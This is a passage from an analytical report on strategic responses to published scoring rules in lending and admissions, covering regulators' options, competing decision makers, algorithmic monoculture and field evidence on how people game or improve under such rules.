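Scaled rules have an ethical advantage because, if everyone responds equally, no one loses their place when the weights double. When the invented lender doubles (0.3, 0.2), each applicant's cost of effort rises from 0.20 to 0.80, and each becomes 0.66 better at repaying. The harm is therefore limited to extra effort, which may be worthwhile for people who benefit from managing their debts better. But moving to the second pair of rules changes who gets a loan. If baselines vary as in the bound on selection chances and the lender accepts the top half, nearly a quarter of those accepted under (0.3, 0.2) would be refused under (0.1, 0.4).

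The lender can also avoid the rules that seem most likely to do damage. It can learn that counselling helps without penalising counselling and waiting for people to default. All four rules in the example have positive weights, and each raises repayment. This precaution fails when a reward has hidden side effects, as with the motorcycle licence, so a lender should start with a small group and stop if outcomes get worse.

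Refusing to experiment can also harm people. If the lender is already penalising counselling, every applicant is worse off under the current rule and will stay worse off until someone finds out. Lenders also change their rules for commercial reasons without calling it an experiment. On balance, a regulator has good grounds to allow small randomised trials of rules that it expects to be harmless, as long as the decision maker honours the published rule for everyone who responded to it. The case for trials is strongest where outcomes arrive within months, and weak for colleges, which would wait years for results while applicants planned their schooling around a temporary rule.

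### Regulating with only bounds on v

Even without a precise estimate of v, a regulator may be able to set bounds on each entry using trials, data from other lenders or expert judgement. It can then calculate a rule's worst-case effect by using the lower bound for every feature with a positive weight and the upper bound for every feature with a negative weight. If that effect is positive, the rule improves outcomes wherever v lies within the bounds.

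Suppose the regulator knows only that the entry of v is between 0.5 and 2.5 for counselling and between 0.6 and 1.2 for payments. With γ = 1, several possible rules compare as follows.

| Weights (counselling, payments) | Lowest possible change in repayment | Highest possible change | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.95, 0.31) | −2.19 | −0.10 | Harmful |
| (−0.71, 0.71), the lender's best rule | −1.34 | 0.49 | Uncertain |
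| (−0.23, 0.97) | 0.00 | 1.05 | At the limit |
| (0, 1) | 0.60 | 1.20 | Safe |
| (0.40, 0.90) | 0.74 | 2.08 | Safe |

Although these bounds are wide, a regulator can use them to clear any rule that doesn't penalise counselling and to reject the rule that penalises it most. The bounds must be on v, which measures the effect of rewarding a feature, rather than on θ*, which measures the effect of the feature itself. A regulator that knew only that motorcycle licences reduce accidents would wrongly clear a rule that rewards licences.

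If the regulator has an estimate of v's direction instead, it can allow for error by raising the minimum cosine. Suppose the true direction is within ψ degrees of the estimate. A rule within 90 − ψ degrees of the estimate can't be more than 90 degrees from the true direction, so the minimum cosine should be just above sin ψ. With 1,000 borrowers under each of the four scaled rules, the estimate would usually be within about 13 degrees, so the minimum should be about 0.22. If the estimate happened to be exactly right, that minimum would reduce the invented lender's total from 1.98 to 1.74 and raise repayment by 0.40. A minimum of 0.5 would allow for an error of up to 30 degrees.

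The regulator must also decide how to treat rules whose effects are uncertain. If it allows every rule that it can't prove harmful, the lender can keep its best rule and has no reason to help anyone learn more about v. If it allows only rules that are safe for every v within the bounds, the lender can go no further than about (−0.23, 0.97), which gives it a total of 1.69 and actually raises repayment by 0.50. If v were known exactly, the lender could get 1.91 under the basic cosine requirement, with no improvement. Uncertainty under the stricter approach therefore costs the lender money and protects applicants. This gives the lender, which holds most of the data, a reason to produce evidence about v, but also a reason to favor evidence that suits it, such as a regression on its own borrowers that estimates α + γv instead of v.

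## When several decision makers compete for the same people

So far, the invented lender has had no competitors. In practice, people often apply to several lenders or colleges at once. They show all of them the same features and can accept only one offer. Vo and colleagues extend their model to this case. A lender's rule now changes the applicants its rivals see, and its rivals' decisions change who is left to borrow from it.

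### One response to every rule

Applicants in the extended model care about their score with each decision maker, and care about some decision makers more than others. With two lenders, their best response is

a = Eᵀ(γ₁θ₁ + γ₂θ₂)

so effort made for one lender also counts with the other. The causal weights can differ between lenders, because different things may lead people to repay different loans. The first lender's improvement direction is v₁ = EEᵀθ₁*, and people's responses change repayment to it by

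(γ₁θ₁ + γ₂θ₂)ᵀv₁

Rivals also affect the prior quality of the people a lender ends up with. Vo and colleagues assume that prior quality is the sum of a part that depends only on the lender's own rule and a part that depends only on its rivals' rules. Rivals can then raise or lower the lender's results, but they cannot change which rule is best for the lender (Proposition 1). If the lender's own part is also linear and its weights have a length of at most one, Theorem 3.5 gives the same best rule as before, α₁ + γ₁v₁ scaled to length one. This rule is best even if all the rivals work together against the lender, so the lender doesn't have to predict what they will do.

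The additivity assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. Suppose applicants fall into four equal groups. One has a good payment record and a high income, one has only the record, one has only the income, and one has neither. Their prior quality is 3, 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Each lender selects on one feature and makes an offer to everyone who has it. Applicants with two offers choose between them at random. The table gives the average prior quality of the first lender's borrowers.

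| First lender selects on | Rival selects on payment record | Rival selects on income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment record | 2.50 | 2.33 |
| Income | 1.67 | 2.00 |

The first lender gains 0.83 in one case and 0.33 in the other by selecting on the payment record instead of income. Additivity requires these gains to be equal, so the assumption fails here. The conclusion still holds in this example because the payment record is the better choice in both cases.

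It would not hold if the lender cared about the total quality of its borrowers and nine in ten people with two offers chose the rival. The lender would then do better by selecting on whichever feature the rival ignored. Vo and colleagues' decision makers care only about average quality, so they don't mind losing most of their applicants.

Their simulation of two colleges gives the theorem weak support. The first college's students average about 0.02 grade points more when it uses its estimated best rule than when it uses its estimated causal weights, whichever of three rules the second college uses. But each average has a standard error of almost 0.03, so the differences could be due to chance.

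### Regulating one lender at a time

Corollary 3.6 shows that the condition that aligns the lender's interests with people's improvement also applies when decision makers compete. If that condition holds, the lender's best rule also adds as much as possible to its applicants' improvement, whatever rules its rivals publish. Vo and colleagues conclude that a regulator can improve the average outcome of one decision maker's selected applicants by regulating that decision maker alone.

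This claim is too strong because the rival lender's rule also affects repayment. The first lender's rule contributes γ₁θ₁ᵀv₁ to the change in repayment, but its rival's rule contributes γ₂θ₂ᵀv₁, which can be negative and larger in magnitude.

Repayment can fall even when both lenders meet the cosine requirement. Suppose the second lender's causal weights are (0.1, 0.9), so that v₂ = (0.4, 0.9), and it publishes the rule (−0.8, 0.6). The rule's cosine with v₂ is 0.22, so it passes. But with γ₂ = 1, it lowers repayment to the *first* lender by 0.74. If the first lender has chosen a rule at the limit of what the regulator permits, its own contribution is about zero and cannot make up the loss.

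A regulator could prevent this by testing each lender's rule against every lender's v. The cruder ban on negative weights also works in this example, because both features help people repay both lenders and each kind of effort changes only one feature, so no rule with positive weights can lower repayment to either lender. With several lenders, the crude ban can protect people better than a cosine requirement applied to each lender separately.

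### Why selection chances are harder to protect

Corollary 3.7 extends the single-firm bound on lost selection chances. It keeps the earlier conditions, requires every lender's α to lie on the same line as its own v, and adds a condition on how the lenders' rules fit together:

θ₂ᵀEEᵀ(θ₁_best − θ₁*) ≥ 0

The left-hand side measures how applicants' scores with the second lender change when the first lender replaces its causal weights with its best rule and applicants shift their effort in response. The condition requires that this shift not lower those scores. If the condition holds, a result in the paper's appendix shows that the switch lowers nobody's chance of selection by the second lender.

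The first lender's causal weights are still (0.4, 0.9), and its best rule under these conditions is (0.87, 0.49). The table shows how its switch changes scores at two possible second lenders, with γ₁ = 1.

| Second lender's causal weights | Rule it publishes | Change in everyone's score there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.7) | causal weights | +0.84 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | its best rule, (0.96, 0.28) | +1.70 |
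| (0.1, 0.9) | causal weights | −0.18 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | its best rule, (0.41, 0.91) | +0.39 |

Vo and colleagues give the lender with causal weights (0.6, 0.7) as an example where the condition holds. The condition fails for the lender with weights (0.1, 0.9) if that lender publishes its causal weights. When the first lender switches, applicants raise counselling by 1.89 units more, and payments by 0.41 units less, than they otherwise would. The second lender puts almost all its weight on payments, so every applicant's score with it falls by 0.18.

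This lowers the second lender's chance of selecting someone who applies to both. If that lender's selection curve rises by at most 0.25 per point of score, as in the earlier example, the chance falls by up to 4.5 percentage points. The second lender scores by its causal weights, so the applicant also actually becomes less likely to repay it than before the switch, even though the first lender has adopted the rule that most improves repayment to itself.

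The bound at the first lender also gets weaker. The extra score λ that protects applicants there now includes γ₂ times the number in the table's last column. If applicants care about both lenders equally, λ falls only from 1.83 to 1.65, so the bound still gives strong protection. But if they care ten times as much about the second lender (γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 1), λ is almost zero and the bound rises from 0.18 to 0.26. A second lender that published (0.6, 0.7) would reduce the bound to 0.01. So failing the condition doesn't by itself remove the protection, and a regulator would do better to calculate λ directly.

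Vo and colleagues say the condition requires "sufficiently similar" environments, which is a little misleading, because the condition depends on whether the second lender rewards the change in behaviour that the first lender's switch causes. The weights (0.6, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9) are both about 17 degrees from the first lender's causal weights, on opposite sides. A lender that scored only counselling would meet the condition even though its rule is 66 degrees away.

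The paper proposes that the regulator tell applicants which decision makers are similar enough. This seems impractical, because a student who wants to study either music or engineering can't be expected to give up one of them so that a theorem's conditions hold. If the number of places is fixed, both gains and losses in selection chances disappear, because everyone's score changes equally, but the effects on repayment remain.

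### Learning the causal weights together

Competition also undermines the scaled-copy method of estimating causal weights. A lender that doubles all its weights still ranks its applicants in the same order. But if a rival changes its rule between the two rounds, the rival makes offers to different people, which changes who borrows from the first lender.

Suppose the first lender publishes (0.3, 0.2) in one round and (0.6, 0.4) in a later one, and between them a rival starts refusing people with insecure jobs. More of these people then borrow from the first lender, and its borrowers' hidden background now lowers repayment by 0.5 on average. Repayment rises by only 0.16 instead of 0.66. If nothing else changes, the lender's two equations now give causal weights of (−0.1, 1.4), so counselling looks harmful. The lender can't correct the error from its own records because they don't separate the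 rival's effect from the effect of its own rule.

Vo and colleagues propose a joint protocol (Definition 2). Every decision maker selects by rank and, over the same two rounds, publishes one rule and then a positive multiple of it. The multiple can differ between decision makers, so one college can double its weights while another triples them. Since everyone responds equally, every college's ranking stays the same and each applicant gets the same offers in both rounds. If people also choose among offers the same way both times, each college enrols the same mix of hidden backgrounds in each round. By Theorem 3.8, each college can then work out its own causal weights from averages over the people who enrol there, using the same kind of equations as a single lender.

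In simulations with two colleges, both recovered their true causal weights when they published their scaled copies in the same rounds, but got biased estimates when they published them in different rounds.

Vo and colleagues then simulated three colleges for 100 rounds. Two followed the protocol together, and the third either joined them or kept its own timetable. When the third joined, its estimates became much more accurate, and the other two colleges' estimates also improved. A coalition that leaves out one competitor is therefore not enough. The simulation assumes that students with several offers choose at random, so it doesn't test what happens when the published rules affect that choice.

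The method needs applicants who value a higher score, for example because it brings a bigger scholarship. If one college doubles its weights and its scholarships grow, some students who would have gone elsewhere might enrol there. The two rounds would then no longer have the same mix of students.

The protocol also allows a multiple of one, so a rival that selects by rank can comply by leaving its rule unchanged while the first lender publishes its two versions. A regulator could therefore order lenders to take turns, with the others keeping their rules fixed. This would take longer but make v easier to estimate. When only one lender changes its weights, the regulator can find the direction of that lender's v from its own weights and outcomes, whereas if every lender rescales at once, a regulator that sees only weights and outcomes must also know how much applicants care about each lender.

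Taking turns also puts less burden of effort on applicants. Suppose two lenders both publish weights of (0.3, 0.2) and applicants care about the two lenders equally. The burden on each applicant is 0.80. It rises to 1.80 if one lender doubles its weights and to 3.20 if both do.

Voluntary participation is unlikely to be enough under either arrangement, because a lender that refuses to take part remains a serious problem. By Theorem 3.5, a lender can find its most profitable rule without knowing its causal weights, so it may have no commercial reason to take part. A lender that suspects its rule is harmful may even have a reason to refuse, since it could keep changing the rule to prevent the regulator from getting reliable evidence about any of the lenders.

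### Coordination and competition law

Under the protocol, competitors would coordinate the rules by which they choose customers, which is risky under European law. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note to the OECD, sets out the current position. Firms must decide independently how to behave in the market, and a firm can break the ban on anti-competitive agreements just by revealing its plans to a competitor, even at a single meeting. The courts also presume that a competitor that receives the information and stays in the market uses it, unless it publicly distances itself from the exchange or reports it.

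The ban covers prices and other sensitive information, including anything about a firm's strategy that real competitors would have no incentive to tell each other. A lender's plan to change its weights next month would probably qualify, since the weights determine which borrowers it competes for.

The lenders in the model publish their rules, which helps because, according to the European Union note, information that firms have made public for legitimate reasons is usually not sensitive. But firms can also use public announcements to signal their intentions to each other, and publishing the rules would not disclose a private agreement about when to publish them.

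A regulator can avoid much of this risk by making the protocol compulsory. The ban does not cover exchanges that the law requires, but it still applies when authorities only encourage an exchange or leave firms discretion over its content. Guidance recommending the protocol would therefore give lenders little protection.

The lenders don't need to tell each other anything. The regulator could set the dates, and each lender could file its weights with the regulator and calculate its estimates from its own borrowers. The regulator would check that each lender's second rule was a multiple of its first. The regulator would need authority over every lender in the market, which may be hard where borrowers can choose lenders in other countries.

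Lenders that buy the same scoring model could coordinate even more easily, because the vendor could rescale the weights for all of them at once. The legal risk would remain, because the note treats a shared algorithm as one way competitors can exchange information.

### When many firms use the same model

If every firm scores people with the same model, they may all reject the same person. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) called this "algorithmic monoculture". They proved that when all firms adopt one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each firm on its own. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extended the concern to firms whose models differ but share training data or an underlying model.

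A shared model also concentrates people's responses. If applicants care equally about two lenders and both penalise counselling with the rule (−0.71, 0.71), repayment falls by about 1.0 instead of 0.5. A shared rule that helps people would likewise double the benefit.

The best evidence on real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. It used 555 models to screen for 1,746 jobs, and 42 of the models served more than one company. Among people who applied for four jobs, the models recommended rejecting 10% from all four. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would imply that about 3% would be rejected from all four. Among people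 who applied for ten jobs, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten.

Bommasani and colleagues then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant was acceptable to at least 52 of them, but people had to apply widely to find one that would recommend them. To get the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, they would have had to apply for 25 jobs that similar people applied for, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. They also had little chance to improve between applications, because pymetrics reused their game results for 330 days.

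This pattern doesn't show how much of the repeated rejection the shared vendor caused, because separate evaluators would also repeatedly reject someone unsuited to most of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment on 108 large American employers, in which rejections looked independent. But that experiment used fictitious applications designed to be equally appealing, so no applicant was a weak candidate everywhere.

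Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separate these explanations more clearly. They asked ten language models from different companies to choose between pairs of invented job applicants, and varied the applicants' apparent race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. The share of applicants excluded was 5.6% with the models' original versions and 17.3% after the further training that turns such models into usable assistants.

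Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about applicants' qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But the further training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. The models were fairly small and chose from short profiles, so the exact rates may not carry over to real hiring, but the results show that firms can't avoid shared biases just by buying models from different companies.

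Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about shared algorithms excluding people is mostly mistaken. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When firms share a ranking and one hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the second, so sharing changes only which ten people miss out. The paper also argues that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every decision depends on one ranking.

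This argument is strong for jobs and college places but weaker for loans. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms will accept more people if firms take everyone above a fixed score, but object that this amounts to assuming more jobs. But a lender that can raise more money can make more loans. If two lenders each make offers to the half of applicants they rank highest, a quarter of applicants get no offer when the rankings are unrelated, and half get none when the rankings are identical. With the causal weights (0.4, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.7) and the baselines used in the bound on selection chances, 45% get no offer.

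The argument also considers only a single round of hiring. Over several years, one unchanging ranking would reject the same people each time, while rankings that differed between firms and changed over time would spread the rejections across more people. Ten people missing one year of work each is probably less harmful than one person missing ten years.

Separate evaluations also have disadvantages for applicants. In the model in Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), firms that use a common algorithm hire less suitable people, but more applicants get their first choice. A common algorithm also reduces the advantage of submitting more applications. When firms evaluate people separately, each application is another chance, which favours those with the time and money to apply widely.

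A ban on shared models would therefore help some applicants and hurt others. There is a stronger case for measuring repeated rejection, which no single employer can do from its own records. Bone and colleagues want central regulators to run standard audits of how closely different firms' biases match. These audits would have to separate shared bias from agreement about qualifications, as their experiment did, because either can cause a high rate of repeated rejection.

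## How people really respond, and what that does to the guarantees

The guarantees that Vo and colleagues prove require applicants to be alike. Everyone must convert effort into features at the same rate, care equally about each decision maker, know the published weights, and respond to them in the best possible way. Vo and colleagues accept that this may overlook large differences between individuals, but they expect the effects of selection to persist in a more realistic model. The trade-off between picking good people and improving people probably would persist, but the protection for applicants is more fragile.

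### A rule that helps on average and harms half

Suppose half of the invented lender's applicants have E = diag(2, 1), as before. The other half have more control over their time, so a unit of effort changes their counselling by three units instead of two, and E = diag(3, 1). The lender publishes the weights (−0.3, 0.95), and γ = 1.

| | E = diag(2, 1) | E = diag(3, 1) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
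| Improvement direction v | (1.6, 0.9) | (3.6, 0.9) | (2.6, 0.9) |
| Change in counselling | −1.20 | −2.70 | −1.95 |
| Change in on-time payments | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Change in score | 1.26 | 1.71 | 1.49 |
| Change in repayment | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.08 |

A regulator that tested this rule against the average v would get a cosine of 0.03 and pass it. But people in the second group give up so much counselling that they become worse at repaying, even though they make more payments on time. Their scores rise by more than the first group's, so the regulator could not detect the harm from the scores.

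The higher scores also get more of the harmed group accepted for loans. With the same baselines as in the bound on selection chances, if a lender accepts the top half of applicants, 59% of its borrowers come from that group, and its average borrower improves by only 0.02. If it accepts only the top tenth, the share is 69% and its average borrower gets worse by 0.04. A test based on averages can therefore give opposite results for applicants and borrowers.

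The lender has a reason to choose a rule like this. When α = (−3, 0.5), the formula for its best rule gives about (−0.27, 0.96), and that rule lowers the second group's repayment by 0.12.

A regulator could catch the problem by requiring θᵀv_g > 0 for every group g, where v_g = E_gE_gᵀθ* is that group's own improvement direction. By the same formula, this would reduce the lender's total by less than 0.1%. The main difficulty is that the regulator must know which groups differ and estimate v_g for each. If 1,000 borrowers face each of the four scaled rules, splitting them into two equal groups raises the standard error for counselling from 0.20 to 0.28, and splitting them into ten raises it to 0.63.

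The scaled-rule method also needs a change. Doubling the weights raises the second group's scores by more, so more of its members get loans, and the borrowers in the two rounds are no longer comparable. During the trial, the lender would have to rank each group separately and accept a fixed share of each.

A regulator could avoid most of this work by raising the minimum cosine. Neither group's v is more than about 10 degrees from the average, so a minimum of 0.18 would protect both. To set that minimum, the regulator needs to know only the most that any group's v can differ from the average. The cruder ban on negative weights would also protect both groups here.

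Some differences between people are harmless. If one group's effort moves every feature twice as far as another's, its v is four times as long but points the same way, so a rule that helps one group helps the other. Differences in how much people care about the score are also harmless with one lender, but they can matter with two. Suppose the first lender publishes its causal weights and the second publishes (−0.8, 0.6), the rule that lowered repayment to the first lender by 0.74. People who care equally about both lenders still become better at repaying the first, but those who care about the second more than roughly twice as much as the first become worse at it.

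Unequal conversion also weakens the bound on lost selection chances. Suppose a minority of applicants work shifts and find counselling hard to attend, so their E is diag(1, 1). The lender replaces its causal weights with (0.87, 0.49), the rule that most improves the majority. The extra score λ that protects applicants is 1.83 for the majority but 0.03 for the minority. For the minority, the bound on the share who lose more than ten percentage points is about 0.25, instead of 0.0002. If places are limited, the majority's response hurts the minority further, because the gap between the groups' score gains grows from 0.48 to 2.28.

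### What the sensitivity tests cover

Vo and colleagues tested two of their assumptions on a single simulated college. In one test, they gradually replaced the conversion matrix shared by all students with a random one for each student, drawn from a distribution that depended on the student's background. In the other, they changed the link between students' baselines and their final features to an S-shaped curve, which gives grades and test scores a minimum and a maximum.

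They measured how much the college gained from its estimated best rule and how accurately each method recovered the causal weights. Performance declined as the assumptions failed, but their methods did no worse than the alternatives. For estimating causal weights, this is a weak comparison because the alternatives were already biased.

Neither test measured what happened to students' outcomes or selection chances. The set-up is also poorly suited to detecting the failure in the lender example. It has only one causal feature, so if each kind of effort changes only one feature, every student's v points the same way and no rule can improve one student while harming another.

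A curved link can matter for protection because effort can then have different effects on people with the same E. Suppose an applicant's payment record is nearly perfect, so effort improves it only half as much as it would for others. Their E is effectively diag(2, 0.5), and the rule (−0.3, 0.95) lowers their repayment by 0.27. The rule can harm people with the best records because they have the least room to make up for the counselling they give up.

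When people differ, the method in Vo and colleagues' appendix recovers only the average of EEᵀ. A regulator would use that average in the average test, which the harmful rule passes, so better estimation of EEᵀ would not solve the problem by itself.

### What people did in Kenya

The best field evidence on these assumptions comes from the Kenyan smartphone experiment described in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). Each week, the app gave every participant a randomly chosen "challenge". In control weeks, the payment did not depend on phone use. In other weeks, participants earned money for one specific behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

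The final stage used challenges like the one that rewarded people for seeming to have a high income. Some people faced a standard rule and others a rule that accounted for manipulation. Some knew only the target, while others also saw the weights and could use a calculator to test different behaviours. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they kept the rules simple and rounded the weights because people in focus groups had struggled with decimals.

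The results support part of the standard model: behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as it should if the burden of effort rises with the square of the effort. The same reward changed the number of texts people sent by an estimated nearly 14 times as much as the number of calls they made. Contrary to the model, people responded less to penalties than to rewards. If borrowers behave the same way, a lender that penalises counselling would do less damage than the model predicts, contrary to the earlier guess that people would find avoidance easier.

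When people knew only the target, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they saw the weights. Many individual estimates were imprecise, but the pattern suggests that people who have to guess a rule often guess wrong.

The table shows the typical error in payments, in dollars, across all the final-stage challenges.

| | Standard rule | Rule that allows for manipulation |
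| --- | --- | --- |
| People know only the target | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| People see the weights | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's prediction if people see the weights | 7.78 | 4.02 |

With the weights visible, the second rule's error was 11% smaller, a statistically significant difference. For the high-earner challenge alone, the difference was 5% and could be due to chance. If the decision maker published the weights and switched to the second rule at the same time, the error rose by 9.3%, compared with 8% in the 2020 version of the paper.

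The model overestimated how much manipulation would damage the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. It was much more accurate for the rule designed to withstand manipulation. A regulator could therefore use such a model to rank rules, but should be cautious about its forecasts for rules that are easy to game.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it 9% easier on average. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, counting differences that the survey questions did not capture. Grouping people by visible characteristics may therefore miss most of the variation.

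The researchers assume that a person who finds one behaviour easy to change finds the others easy in the same proportion. If so, everyone's v points the same way and the average test is safe. As support, they show that responses vary most between people for the behaviours that are easiest to change. But the same pattern could arise if some people could easily change their texts and others their calls. A regulator would need to check whether the *same* people find both easy to change.

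Such differences are hard to measure if each person appears only once, as most loan applicants do. When Björkegren and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen week of data for each participant and repeated this many times, the average cost of changing each behaviour stayed close to the estimate from the full data. But the estimated effect of technical skills, about 0.08 on a logarithmic scale in the full data, had a standard deviation of 0.98 across repetitions, so even its sign was unreliable.

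Expert judgement is a poor substitute for the experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and research staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment. In simulations, rules based on the survey did much better than the standard rule for one target and about the same for another.

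The experiment tested only gaming. In the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues say their model excludes behaviours that affect the outcome. Sending more texts presumably doesn't raise anyone's income. A regulator can use this kind of experiment to learn how people respond, but needs other evidence on whether responding helps them.

### Misjudged weights and borrowed advice

Even people given an explanation of the weights can misjudge them. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to spend a limited budget on changing the features that an algorithm scored. Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias was stronger when there were more features or the weights were less equal. When the weights were similar, some participants spent too much on whichever feature started lower.

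A rule's effect on outcomes depends on the weights people think it has. For applicants with E = diag(2, 1), the rule (−0.3, 0.95) raises repayment by 0.38 if they perceive it correctly, but lowers repayment by 0.13 if they perceive it as (−0.5, 0.75). The same kind of mistake can also help. Applicants who perceive the causal weights (0.4, 0.9) as (0.6, 0.7) improve by 1.59 instead of 1.45. Ebrahimi and colleagues' model treats weights as shares of a whole, so it is unclear how people would misjudge a negative weight.

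If people care only about reaching a pass mark, misjudgment also leads to unequal effort. Some people who could pass don't try, because they think they have already passed or have no chance. Others make an effort that is unnecessary or can't get them over the mark. A firm can lose from this if qualified people fall short while unqualified people do more than they need to and get in.

People may also respond to the mere presence of an algorithm. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite 2025 research that found candidates present themselves as more analytical when they face an algorithmic assessment. Changing the algorithm's weights would not necessarily change this response.

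Advice from language models could have a similar effect. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings: hiring, loans, law school, personal income and public assistance. It compared the best response in a formal model with advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which were not given the decision rule.

On average, the advice raised scores and real qualifications about as much as the formal response did in most settings, and GPT-5's advice did better in two of them. The advice also varied more between people and spread effort more evenly across features. These results are encouraging for using formal models to predict averages, but less so for a guarantee that must hold for each group. The study is also weak evidence about real applicants, since none took part and the simulated ones followed the advice exactly. In two of the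 five settings, every feature applicants could change was a cause of the outcome, so they could not game the rule.

If applicants rely on general advice, a regulator has less influence over their behaviour. The cosine requirement works by changing the weights people respond to. Someone who follows advice that doesn't depend on those weights will behave the same way after the lender changes them, though the new weights will still affect who gets a loan.

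### When a signal becomes cheap

Estimates of how people respond go out of date when new tools make a feature easier to change. Björkegren and colleagues suggest modelling the underlying costs so that a decision maker could predict how manipulation would change if, for example, the price of calls changed. Similarly, language models now let an applicant who once needed an hour to tailor a cover letter produce one in seconds, which is why cover letters became less informative on Freelancer.com.

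A writing tool can change both parts of v. It increases E because the same effort improves the text more. It can also reduce the causal weight if people benefited from writing the text themselves and the tool now writes it for them.

Suppose the invented lender also scores a written budget plan. When people write their own plans, each unit of effort raises the plan's quality by one unit, and each unit of quality raises repayment by 0.5. The lender publishes weights of −0.3 on counselling, 0.3 on payments and 0.9 on the plan. Then a tool starts writing the plans. Each unit of effort now raises quality by two units, but a better plan no longer raises repayment.

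| | Before the tool | After the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry of v for the plan | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rise in score | 1.26 | 3.69 |
| Change in repayment | 0.24 | −0.21 |

The lender hasn't changed its rule, which met the requirement when the regulator tested it. But the rule now makes people worse at repaying, while their scores rise almost three times as much as before. The plan no longer makes up for the harm from penalising counselling.

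When signals become easier to produce, decision makers can also change their rules. Employers on Freelancer.com, for example, seemed to rely more on reputation scores. A past record is harder to change quickly, so a rule based on it leaves less room for gaming but also gives people less opportunity to improve. Able workers can lose out, as they did in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, so a regulator that had approved the old weights would need to check whether the new ones reduce people's chances of being selected, as well as how they affect outcomes.

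Easier gaming also weakens an argument for transparency. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision makers can usually disclose a lot about their systems without encouraging gaming, partly because people will game a system only if they can easily change a feature enough to affect the decision. Writing tools make such changes easier for any feature based on text. A lender might safely have published the weight it gave to budget plans before such tools existed, but not afterwards.

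People's responses can also correct an algorithm's mistakes, according to the same paper, so not every use of these tools is gaming. For example, a writing tool that removes grammatical errors can make a score fairer to careful applicants who are not native speakers, though it also helps careless applicants hide their errors. Other tools, such as an app that helps borrowers pay on time, could make real improvement easier. The old estimate of v would then understate the benefit of rewarding payments.

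A regulator therefore can't assume that an easier action always has a worse effect. When a tool spreads, the regulator should widen its bounds on the affected entry of v until it has new evidence. For the budget plan, the lower bound should be zero, which would make the lender's rule fail the worst-case test. Scores that rise quickly while repayment stays flat or falls are a useful early warning, but a regulator would have to allow for changes in the economy and in who applies. A new randomised trial would give better evidence if its participants have access to the same tools as other applicants.

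## Turning a condition into a requirement that can be enforced

A regulator that has estimated the improvement direction v must still decide what to demand of the lender. It could limit the weights the lender may publish, pay the lender for improving people, judge it by how its borrowers repay, or allow any rule and audit afterwards. These options require different knowledge and fail in different ways.

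| Form of requirement | What the regulator must know | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on the weights | The direction of v, or bounds on it | The lender has no reason to go beyond the limit |
| Payment for improvement | How much people improved; to set the rate in advance, also α, γ and the length of v | Outcomes still fall if the rate is too low |
| Test of results | How the lender's borrowers repay | The lender can pass by picking different people |
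| Audit after deployment | The rule in use, and either v or the outcomes of a comparison group | People have already responded to the rule |

The cosine requirement of Vo and colleagues is a limit on the weights, and the regulator can check it before anyone applies.

### Paying for improvement

Suppose the regulator instead pays the lender s for each unit by which people's responses raise average repayment, and charges it at the same rate for each unit of decline. A unit of improvement is already worth 1 to the lender, because its borrowers repay more. The payment changes the lender's objective to

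Q(θ) = (α + (1 + s)γv)ᵀθ + β

The best rule now points along α + (1 + s)γv. Outcomes stop falling when this vector is at right angles to v, which happens when

s = −αᵀv / (γ|v|²) − 1

For the lender that penalises counselling, αᵀv is −4.35, |v|² is 3.37 and γ is 1, so s is about 0.29. Paying the lender an extra 29% of what measured improvement is already worth to it is just enough to stop outcomes from falling. This figure is calculated from the published formula for the best rule, but Vo and colleagues propose a limit rather than a payment.

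The next table shows what higher rates would achieve. Amounts are averages per borrower and leave out the constant β.

| Rate s | Weights (counselling, payments) | Improvement | Lender's total before the payment | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.49 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 0.29 | (−0.49, 0.87) | 0 | 1.91 | 0 |
| 0.50 | (−0.31, 0.95) | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.18 |
| 0.875 | (0, 1) | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.79 |
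| 2 | (0.49, 0.87) | 1.57 | 0.53 | 3.14 |

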